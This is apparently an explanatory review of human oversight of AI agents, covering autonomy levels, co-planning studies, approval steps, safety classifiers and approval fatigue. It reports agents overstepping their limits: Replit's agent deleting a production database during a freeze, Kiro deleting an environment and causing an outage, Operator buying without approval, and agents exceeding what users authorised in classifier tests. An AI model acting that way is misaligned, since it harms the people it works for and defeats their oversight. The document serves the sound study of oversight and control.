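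An agent's level is also hard to measure. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would become invalid if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. To assign a level, a tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then allow approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeded often enough. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because it lacks the ability to finish or because it is waiting for permission that no one gives. In either case, the agent would receive a lower level, although the scale is meant to separate autonomy from capability. Notes on what the user had to do might help to distinguish the two cases.

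### What a level leaves out

Some organisations already use these levels to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

Wang and colleagues object that an autonomy level describes the user's role but doesn't predict which failures will follow. All 12 of their failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy, so they argue that lowering the level changes the form a failure takes rather than whether it happens.

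The second half of this claim goes further than the evidence given for it, because incident reports cannot show whether products with less autonomy fail less often. The form of a failure also matters, since a wrong price is a nuisance in a list of suggestions but costs money on a completed order.

An agent's autonomy level is a reasonable starting point for a risk assessment, but the assessment also needs a list of what the agent can reach. Suppose two ticket-buying agents both treat the user as an approver. One has a $100 card, and the other is logged in to an account with no spending limit. They have the same level, but the second could do much more harm. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give a similar example from the safety policies of AI companies, some of which treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. An agent that can do this after one simple approval is about as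 risky as one that needs no approval.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths in the program, selects tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that developers should not build systems at this top level.

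The researchers collected statements about agents from research, marketing and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. For some, such as efficiency, both the benefits and the risks increase. For privacy, safety and security, they found that the risk grows as people give up control, because developers can no longer restrict what the agent runs. They saw no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh this risk. They also described a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake.

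Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities. They are responding to people who want full autonomy, some of whom hope it would compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change.

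The case against fully autonomous agents judges the direction of the risks without measuring their size, and its missile alarm example is more relevant to nuclear weapons than to shopping. A bigger problem is that the definition of full autonomy is inconsistent. In the argument itself, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but on the scale it only has to write and run code, which ordinary programming agents do routinely. Many people who accept the argument against the first kind of agent would not object to the second, at least if the code runs somewhere it can do no harm.

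Feng, McDonald and Zhang instead reserve the top level of their scale for an agent whose user can only switch it off. An agent that writes its own code but asks permission before running it would be at the top of the other scale and no higher than level 4 on theirs. They also think the risks of their top level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions are closed environments, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and tasks so complex that a user's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse. Neither exception applies to a museum ticket agent, and it is hard to see why its user should be unable to pause it.

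### Rules, permissions and sandboxes

Short of choosing a lower level, designers have several ways to limit what an agent may do.

| Pattern | For the museum tickets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User-written rule | "Ask me before buying anything non-refundable" | The agent has to work out whether a ticket is refundable |
| Scoped permission | A card that works only at the museum, up to $100 | Tickets for the wrong day may cost less than $100 |
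| Expiring permission | The card stops working on Saturday evening | The agent can misuse it before then |
| Sandbox (an isolated place to work) | A browser with no access to the family's files | Damage done through the browser itself |

Feng and colleagues included user-written rules and sandboxes among their six patterns. In the programs they describe, a user's rules override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. They warn that rules are often ambiguous, that an agent might nudge its user towards approving something, and that an attacker could add a rule that switches off the built-in safeguards. They also found that many products show users when an agent is working in a sandbox, but not whether the sandbox still works. They would like interfaces to show the sandbox's age and any sign that the agent's activity has leaked out of it, although a bad indicator could make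 a broken sandbox appear to work.

A rule is weakest when it exists only as text. An instruction such as "never spend more than $100" is one sentence among everything the model reads, including the original request, web pages and error messages. The model will usually follow it, but the instruction cannot block a payment if the model doesn't. If the agent is given a card with a $100 limit, the bank will decline a $140 payment. The bank's software does not read the conversation, so the limit holds even if a clever argument, a misleading web page or a mistake in reasoning leads the model to attempt the payment.

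In July 2025, a company founder imposed a freeze on Replit's coding agent, repeatedly telling it not to change anything. The agent deleted the company's production database, then reported that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Wang and colleagues conclude that a typed prohibition is only a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. If the agent's account had lacked the right to delete the database, the founder would not have had to rely on the agent to obey the freeze.

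Written rules are still useful because most of what users want from an agent, such as "somewhere the children will enjoy", is not something a bank can enforce. It makes sense to write down preferences, where a lapse is annoying, and to withhold permission for anything that would do serious harm. But permissions only work if somebody sets them correctly. Software enforced the limits on the PocketOS token, yet those limits allowed far more than the token's stated purpose.

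### Kiro and the two-person check

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for tracking customers' spending went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Wang and colleagues, an engineer had assigned Kiro to fix a bug. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

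The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that two people normally have to sign off on Kiro's changes, but that the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. Gizmodo adds that Amazon was treating Kiro as an extension of the engineer, so the change went through without approval. Wang and colleagues think the agent took on the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's access, so a check meant to involve a second person depended on someone who was no longer making the decision.

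Amazon disputes much of this. In a statement, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage was extremely limited and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer's overly broad role was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

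The two sides also disagree about whether it happened more than once. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times there had been two outages in recent months, both small and "entirely foreseeable", after engineers let the agent resolve a problem on its own. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both accounts could be true, because the other incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service, according to Gizmodo's summary of the original report.

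Both accounts attribute the outage to a role with too many permissions. Amazon's distinction between access and autonomy is useful here, because a narrower role would have prevented the outage whether a person or an agent had decided to delete the environment. But autonomy may also have mattered. Companies require a second signature because one decision-maker may choose badly, and here the choice was apparently Kiro's. Amazon explained how Kiro behaves by default, but it did not make clear, in its statement or its comment to The Stack, whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion. If the engineer did not, a required pause for approval might have prevented the outage even with the wrong permissions.

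Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. One way to close the gap would be to give the agent its own account, with fewer permissions than its operator has, and require approval from someone other than the engineer who assigned the task.

### What an agent keeps between tasks

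The engineer's permissions existed before Kiro started on the bug, and permissions often outlast the job they were granted for. Microsoft's Copilot could still retrieve material, including some passwords and keys, from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it used copies saved while they were public. Wang and colleagues describe this as authority that nobody renewed, narrowed or took back. A family that keeps its ticket agent for a year could have the same problem if the agent still has the card and the email login from its first errand. An expiry date helps because the user does not have to remember to remove the agent's access.

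Agents also store information about users, which can become outdated. Suppose the ticket agent recorded that the family has two children under six, who get in free. A year later, one of them has turned six, and the agent books the wrong tickets. Feng and colleagues propose that users should be able to see what an agent has stored about them, including what it has inferred, and to change, delete or add entries. They want regulators to stop developers from hiding these controls deep in a settings menu.

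The last seven of Microsoft's 2019 guidelines cover similar ground, but none of them requires a product to show its user what it remembers.

| Guideline | What a visible, editable memory would add |
|---|---|
| 12. Remember recent interactions | The user sees what the agent has kept, and can delete it |
| 13. Learn from user behavior | The user can correct a wrong conclusion, such as a child's age |
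| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | The user may be able to find out why the agent has started behaving differently |
| 15. Encourage granular feedback | One correction can fix the belief behind several bad choices |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | The user can check what the agent actually learned from a "dislike" |
| 17. Provide global controls | The user can remove one memory without switching them all off |
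| 18. Notify users about changes | Very little, since users have to open the list to notice a change |

An editable list also has weaknesses. ChatGPT began addressing some people by first names inferred from earlier conversations, including people who had switched off memory and personalisation. An evaluator who inspected the settings would have found the right controls and no sign that they had failed. Users also have to open the list and recognise what is wrong with it, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether they do. The surveys by Li and colleagues don't show this either, because participants never used the products they rated.

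Zhu and colleagues recommend recording users' goals and values as well as their past actions. An agent that has recorded only that the family visited a museum at nine in the morning cannot tell whether they like early starts or had a train to catch. Zhu and colleagues also cite research by Newman and colleagues, who found that the preferences people state at the beginning of a session often differ from what they then do, and drift over time. An agent should therefore keep updating its picture of the user. But Zhu and colleagues also recommend that agents behave consistently, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. Designers have to decide how quickly an agent should revise its picture of a user, since guideline 14 recommends adapting cautiously but doesn't specify a speed.

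Small changes can also add up to a large one. In one case, a Claude agent ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers talked it into lowering prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, and the business went broke. The agent still had its original goal of making a profit, and the problem became clear only in the accumulated results, so correcting a single memory would probably not have saved the business. A minimum price enforced by the till might have saved it, however persuasive the customers were.

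### Habits of reliance

Months of good results also lead users to stop checking, as with the Tesla driver who hardly touched the wheel on his last trip. The car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings while Autopilot was engaged. Bainbridge recommended alarms because people cannot watch a reliable system for long, but an alarm is not much help to someone who has learned that nothing usually goes wrong.

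Guidelines 12 to 18 don't address this. They help a product remember and adapt, which is useful but also gives people more reason to rely on it. Zhu and colleagues include a principle on preventing unhealthy dependency. They tell designers to remove features that encourage it, such as flattery and exaggerated claims about what the agent can do, and to make sure the product preserves the user's own competence.

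How much competence is worth preserving depends on the task. Few people will mind forgetting how to buy museum tickets online, but a programmer who can no longer read code cannot properly supervise a coding agent. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, in the collaborator role described by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the user keeps part of the work, such as analysing the data while the agent reads and summarises reports. However, Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

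## Planning and carrying out work together

Checking everything an agent does can take as much effort as doing the job, so many designers let people check a plan first. A plan for buying museum tickets, for example, takes a few seconds to read, and changing a line in it is easy because the agent has not done anything yet. After the agent has paid, the same change may require a refund.

None of the 18 guidelines published in 2019 mentions a plan, because most of the features they were based on had no steps to lay out in advance. An agent delivers its result only after a series of actions, so its plan may be the only thing a person can judge before it acts.

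In co-planning, a person and an agent edit a written plan together before the agent carries it out. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe "plan modes" of this kind as standard in programming agents. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give four reasons for the practice:

- The plan can reveal that the user and the agent understand the task differently.
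- Users can add what they know, such as which website sells the right laptop charger.
- Some users plan better than the agent in their own field.
- Someone who has seen the plan may not need to watch the work as closely.

The last reason is the riskiest, because it assumes that the agent will do what the plan describes.

### From first draft to saved plan

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, consists of several agents behind one interface. A lead agent, the orchestrator, talks to the user, writes the plan and assigns tasks to the other agents, which browse the web, write code or handle files.

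When a request arrives, the orchestrator first decides whether it is clear. "Get museum tickets for Saturday" leaves out how many people are going, so the orchestrator might ask. It then drafts a plan in which every step has a title, some details and the name of whoever will do it. A plan for the tickets might look like this:

| Step | Details | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Check the opening hours | Find the museum's website and note Saturday's hours | Web agent |
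| Compare ticket types | Find the cheapest combination for two adults and two children | Web agent |
| Fill the basket | Select tickets for Saturday morning | Web agent |
| Pay | Enter the card details | User |

The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or type a message such as "only use the museum's own website". The orchestrator revises the plan and shows it again until the user accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences so people could easily read and edit the plan. A plan written as a computer program could include branches, such as trying the afternoon if the morning is sold out, but fewer users could check it.

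Once the user accepts, the orchestrator works through the steps in order. Before each instruction, it checks whether the current step is complete, whether the plan still makes sense and which agent should act next. If the museum is closed on Saturday, the orchestrator can draft a new plan, which the user must also approve.

The user and the orchestrator can each interrupt the other. The user can pause the work, send a message, or take over the browser, change the tickets, and hand back control. The orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team. Its instructions allow it to ask the user to clarify the task, or to help when the other agents are stuck, for example at a CAPTCHA. It also requests approval before some risky actions. The developers settled on these instructions through informal use because they had no data on when to interrupt someone.

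When the task is finished, the user can save it as a new plan for reuse. A language model writes this plan from the record of the work, including the user's messages. The family could attach the plan to next year's request and change only the date. A correction such as "only use the museum's own website" could carry over, but so could outdated details.

Turning an agent's work into a reusable plan may also help people review that work. In an experiment in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged more accurately whether an agent had completed a task when they saw the finished run as a reusable workflow instead of a chat.

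### Simulated and real users of Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a user's help improves Magentic-UI's results on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that each have one correct answer and require tools such as a web browser. They used language models to simulate the user.

| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
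| A more capable model than the agents' | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model as the agents', with a human-written plan for solving the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The simulated user did more than answer a very small number of questions. It also commented on the plan before work started and supplied the final answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks for the user with the human-written plan. The total gain with that user was about 22 percentage points, so much of it may have come from the user supplying final answers rather than from the two working together.

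Mozannar and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the value of human help, since a real user can step in at any time. That may be too optimistic, because few real users already have a written solution. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, and a stronger agent may gain less from the same help.

The team then watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out the savings from annual aquarium passes. They gave the system an average of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine agreed that it was easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently.

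Most participants who edited a plan did so to add their own preferences. Several found that the agents followed the plan faithfully, while others complained that the system ignored their changes, especially once work was under way. One participant noticed the system looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and decided to trust it anyway, though they could have corrected it in a few seconds.

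The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone saved time. It mainly shows that people can understand and use a shared plan, and that they have preferences worth adding to it.

### Who does which step

Magentic-UI's orchestrator tries the other agents before asking the user. Cocoa, a document editor for scientists, lets users choose which steps to do themselves. Before building it, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves.

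In Cocoa, the user highlights a question in a document and chooses one of several plans the agent proposes. A switch beside each step assigns it to the user or the agent. The user can run one step at a time, correct its result, and rewrite the remaining steps. A parent buying museum tickets this way might let the agent look up prices, see that a family ticket is cheaper, and change the rest of the plan.

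Sixteen researchers each worked on two questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chat assistant built on the same agent. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat assistant, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat assistant. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent 15% of the session correcting results or doing steps themselves in Cocoa, compared with 3% correcting results in the chat. They accepted much of what the agent proposed, editing only 28 of the 86 steps and reassigning 15.

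In a single session with Cocoa, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more of the work for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing the main idea. A single session may therefore misrepresent how people want to divide work with an agent. But seven volunteers is a very small sample, and participants who disliked Cocoa had little reason to sign up for the extra week.

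The comparison also can't show which part of Cocoa made the difference, because the chat had neither an editable plan nor a way to run steps separately. Feng and colleagues measured what people thought of the results rather than the quality of the research.

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that puts the agent in charge. The agent divides up the task, keeps track of it and calls on the person much as it would call on a search engine. They cite a meta-analysis which found that combining people with AI often made results worse when the AI was better at the task on its own. They suspect this happens because people still have to coordinate the work.

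The agent uses a profile of what the person can contribute. For the museum trip, the profile might include a capability (judging which exhibition the children would enjoy), information (the children's ages) and authority (to consent to the payment).

Of the 32 people in the experiment, half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each completed one 15-minute task with Human Tool and a similar one with a chat assistant that had the same model and tools. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with Human Tool and 72.7% with the chat assistant. A language model scored the stories for quality, giving an average of 68.4 with Human Tool and 58.6 with the chat assistant, and human raters also preferred the Human Tool versions. People reported significantly less mental effort with Human Tool only on the story tasks.

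These are good results, but Human Tool combined the profile with step-by-step guidance and instructions on how to talk to the person, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Tang and colleagues also reported mainly the measures that showed a significant difference, so the benefits may look more uniform than they were. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent, and the researchers suggest adding brief checkpoints.

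An agent in charge also has to know what to ask. In the planning tests by Tang, Fan and colleagues described earlier, even the best model missed many of the facts that mattered. For example, a profile showing that parents know their children's ages doesn't help an agent that never asks for those ages.

The different tasks help reconcile the two studies. Scientists working on their own ideas had reasons to do the interesting parts themselves, whereas people given 15 minutes to plan an assigned trip had little reason to want to manage the planning. Buying museum tickets is more like planning the assigned trip, and most families would probably be happy to answer two questions and let the agent do the rest.

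### When edits help and when they do harm

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these experiments, gives the most reason for caution. In it, 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated errands. One group could edit the plan, another could correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth neither. Three errands began with a flawed plan and three with a correct one.

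Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average calibration score was about 0.50 in all four groups, so the chance to edit plans did not make people better at judging them.

The results for individual errands show that people reached that average by trusting nearly every plan, not by guessing. They judged correctly 75% to 97% of the time on errands that began with a correct plan, depending on the errand and the group, but only 3% to 27% of the time on errands that began with a flawed one. Someone who trusts every plan will score exactly 0.50 if half the plans are flawed. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

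The table shows how editing affected the researchers' ratings of the plans, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the agent's results when it then worked without supervision.

| Errand | Original plan | Average after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
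| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing the plan clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The original plan put two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Users who noticed the problem could split the step in two, though most did not.

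A plan rated 5 can't improve, so some of the apparent harm to good plans comes from the rating scale. The alarm results are harder to dismiss because a fifth of the successful outcomes disappeared. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps only 183 times, so they may have removed details that the agent needed.

Participants also had no preferences of their own to add to the errand plans, because their written instructions already contained the correct answer. Adding preferences may be the best reason to edit a plan, and it was mostly why Magentic-UI's users did so. If a parent adds "not before ten, because the youngest sleeps late", the plan should improve, because the agent could not have known this.

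A user's edit is therefore most likely to help when it adds something only the user knows or fixes a flaw the user understands. Changing a plan that already works is most likely to do harm, particularly if other steps depend on the part that changed. For example, a user who moves the museum visit to Sunday in the basket step may leave unchanged an earlier step that checks Saturday's hours.

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested how well a language model deals with such dependencies. They deliberately broke correct plans and gave the model written feedback on how to repair them. On the arithmetic problems, 84% of the revised plans led to the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan, compared with 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected steps. The difference was especially large when the plan lacked a step (86% against 13%). A product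 that lets users change one step should therefore check the others as well.

Better editing tools may not solve the problem. In the same study, 13 employees of a research laboratory repaired faulty plans with basic tools and with advanced ones, which could merge steps or rewrite a selected part. They produced slightly better plans with the basic tools. As the sessions went on, they trusted the advanced tools more but checked results less, apparently because they were tired.

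Most people may not edit an agent's plan much. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people build spreadsheets, such as a household budget, with and without a plan mode. Only ten changed the first plan, and two of them edited it directly. But participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, most of which it asked before drafting the plan. They stated 14% of their requirements after seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet when they used the plan mode, compared with 41% when they didn't.

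Participants made fewer rounds of corrections with the plan mode (1.4 on average instead of 2.2) and mostly preferred it, but they took longer overall (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8). The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without it. The plan mode, which Microsoft has since added to Excel, mainly moved the discussion earlier. That is a modest benefit for a spreadsheet, which is easy to correct later, but it would matter more for something hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

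### Good plans with wrong results

In the six-errand experiment, 717 attempts had a top-rated plan, but 235 of them (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and current agents should produce far fewer invalid actions.

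The trip to Japan shows an error that may be more persistent. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. With no human involvement, 6% of attempts succeeded. When people could correct each action but not edit the plan, 23% succeeded. Most of these people still missed the mistake, and being able to correct actions made no significant difference on the other errands.

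A plan works well for recording what the user wants, such as four tickets for Saturday morning from the museum's own website. It cannot include what neither the user nor the agent knows yet, such as a closure or a sold-out morning. It also leaves out most of what the agent will do. Mozannar and colleagues measured the length of Magentic-UI's plans on four benchmarks, and on three of them the median was two steps. One step could cover many clicks, and the agents sometimes did more than the step's description called for.

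Longer plans would omit less but take more time to read, and some participants in the six-errand experiment already found their plans too detailed. However long the plan is, a parent who accepts "Select tickets for Saturday morning" has confirmed only which day the family wants. The agent may still click on Sunday, so someone would have to check the basket before the agent pays.

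## Approving, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

Action approval means that the agent may not take a specific step until a person consents, such as when someone checks the basket before the agent pays. Approval comes before an action, interruption during it, and reversal afterwards. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected show that products make it easy to give an agent authority and hard to limit it. Most of the controls people had were all-or-nothing, such as switching off a whole feature.

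| Control | Buying museum tickets | Nearest 2019 guideline | What the guideline takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent shows the basket and waits for a yes | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Ignoring a suggestion has the same effect as refusing it |
| Interruption | The parent stops the agent when it opens a reseller's website | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Nothing done so far needs cleaning up |
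| Reversal | The parent cancels the order and gets the money back | 9. Support efficient correction | The thing that needs correcting still exists |

Both guidelines assume that nothing irreversible has happened yet. An approval step makes that assumption true again by turning an action back into a suggestion that the user can dismiss. Stopping and undoing have to work even when something irreversible may already have happened.

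### How an agent decides when to ask

Requiring approval for every click would make an agent impractical, so the system has to determine which actions need it. Magentic-UI, described by Mozannar and colleagues, combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Its developers labelled each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent can do it without approval. Uploading a file always is, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button may be, since one button opens a menu and another pays for tickets, so a separate language model judges whether each proposed click needs approval. Users can also list the websites the agent may visit, and it needs permission to go anywhere else.

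The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI disagreed about how often it should ask for approval. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket, but two wanted more approvals than necessary so that they wouldn't miss any decisions. Those who mentioned payments wanted to approve them. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no that would let them change the plan immediately.

Some programming agents now also let a model approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review. A second model, the classifier, checks most other actions and allows or blocks them. When it blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason, and Claude looks for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

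The classifier has to determine whether the user authorised an action, a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The classifier would block this. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. The limited input also means that when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

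Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar classifier for Cursor, another programming agent. This classifier can open files before deciding, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script does.

In Anthropic's tests, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases of overstepping, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

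The approval step can fail no matter how a system decides when to ask. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip the step, as Operator did when it bought the eggs, or inherit a person's right to approve, as they think Kiro did. The step may also be missing for the one operation that matters, or people may stop reading the requests.

In the Replit case, the approval step was missing. The founder had declared a freeze, but the software ran the agent's commands without waiting for the founder's approval. The founder learned only afterward that the agent had deleted the production database (the live one that a business runs on). To prevent this, the approval step would have to be part of the program that executes the commands, where the agent cannot overrule it.

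### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

OpenAI's browsing agents have used supervision as well as confirmation requests. In 2025, Operator and the later ChatGPT agent had a watch mode that required the user to supervise the agent directly in sensitive places such as financial websites and email. Feng and colleagues report that the agents also stopped taking their regular screenshots there. They warn that users may not pay attention even when they have to watch, and that a mode that comes on too often will keep interrupting the work. OpenAI updates these products frequently, so the details may have changed.

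Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how well people supervise an agent on manipulative websites. They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites for 16 tasks, each with one manipulative design, or "dark pattern". Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal. The table shows the share of people who avoided the manipulation in six of the tasks.

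| Manipulation | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| An extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| A consent box with confusing wording | 45% | 82% |
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People did better as supervisors on ten of the 16 tasks, equally well on four and worse on two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, apparently by including the ties.) Operator itself may account for much of the improvement. When the researchers ran it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs of those 11 tasks went well at least 91% of the time. On the five tasks where Operator would have left the decision to the user,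 the rate ranged from 25% to 82%.

Participants in this study also lost nothing by refusing, whereas a parent who abandons a real purchase doesn't get the museum tickets. Many participants avoided a manipulation by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, often without having spotted what was wrong.

Supervising the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's plan on one side of the screen and its browser on the other, often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

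Tang and colleagues conclude that a confirmation request should show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it noticed or ignored. A request to buy museum tickets might list the seller, the day, the total with fees, the refund terms and a cheaper family ticket. A request that reads only "Approve payment?" leaves all of this out. The researchers did not test such a detailed request, and a long one might go unread. One participant just wanted to see the agent's top three choices and pick one.

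### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so this figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading the requests. Users were less likely to approve Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted, which may explain some of the difference.

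An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

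Suppose the ticket agent takes 60 actions, the last of which is a payment to a fraudulent reseller. If the agent asks about every action, the payment request comes after 59 others, and a parent who behaves like the testers late in a session refuses it 5% of the time. If the agent asks only about the payment, the parent refuses it 17% of the time. Over 100 such errands, the parent would stop 17 bad payments if the agent asked only about the payment, but five if it asked about every action.

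The agent that asks less often has to recognise which actions are dangerous. If it brings a share *r* of them to the parent, the parent stops 17*r* of every 100. This is more than the five stopped when an agent asks about everything, as long as *r* is above 5/17, or about 29%. The agent could therefore miss two thirds of the dangerous actions and still do slightly better.

Neither result is good, though. Even if the agent recognises every dangerous payment, 83 of the 100 go through. A card that works only at the museum would have declined all of them.

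Most approval requests in a real session would also concern harmless actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. An agent that asked about every action would send around 124 requests about reversible actions for each one about an irreversible action, and its user would learn that approving without reading almost never has consequences.

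The experiment has some weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own database is at stake. The drop from 17% to 5% could reflect tiredness as well as the number of requests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it wants customers to let its agent run for longer.

Data from real use suggest the same thing but are also hard to interpret. In sessions flagged for review by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they are doing, and a model graded the harm.

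Many users had been switching approvals off. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, when Claude Code still asked about each action by default, new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By June, half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules exempting certain commands from approval, and many of these were so broad that they let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks completely off.

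Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The Decoder, reporting on the same study, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger, so the rise in interruptions shows that people are still steering the agent, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch a harmful command in time.

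### When the stop command does not stop the agent

Some systems, such as Magentic-UI, let users take over a step and do it themselves, as well as interrupt the agent. One participant told Magentic-UI to use weekend prices and found it choosing Monday's, the kind of mistake a person can fix in a few clicks.

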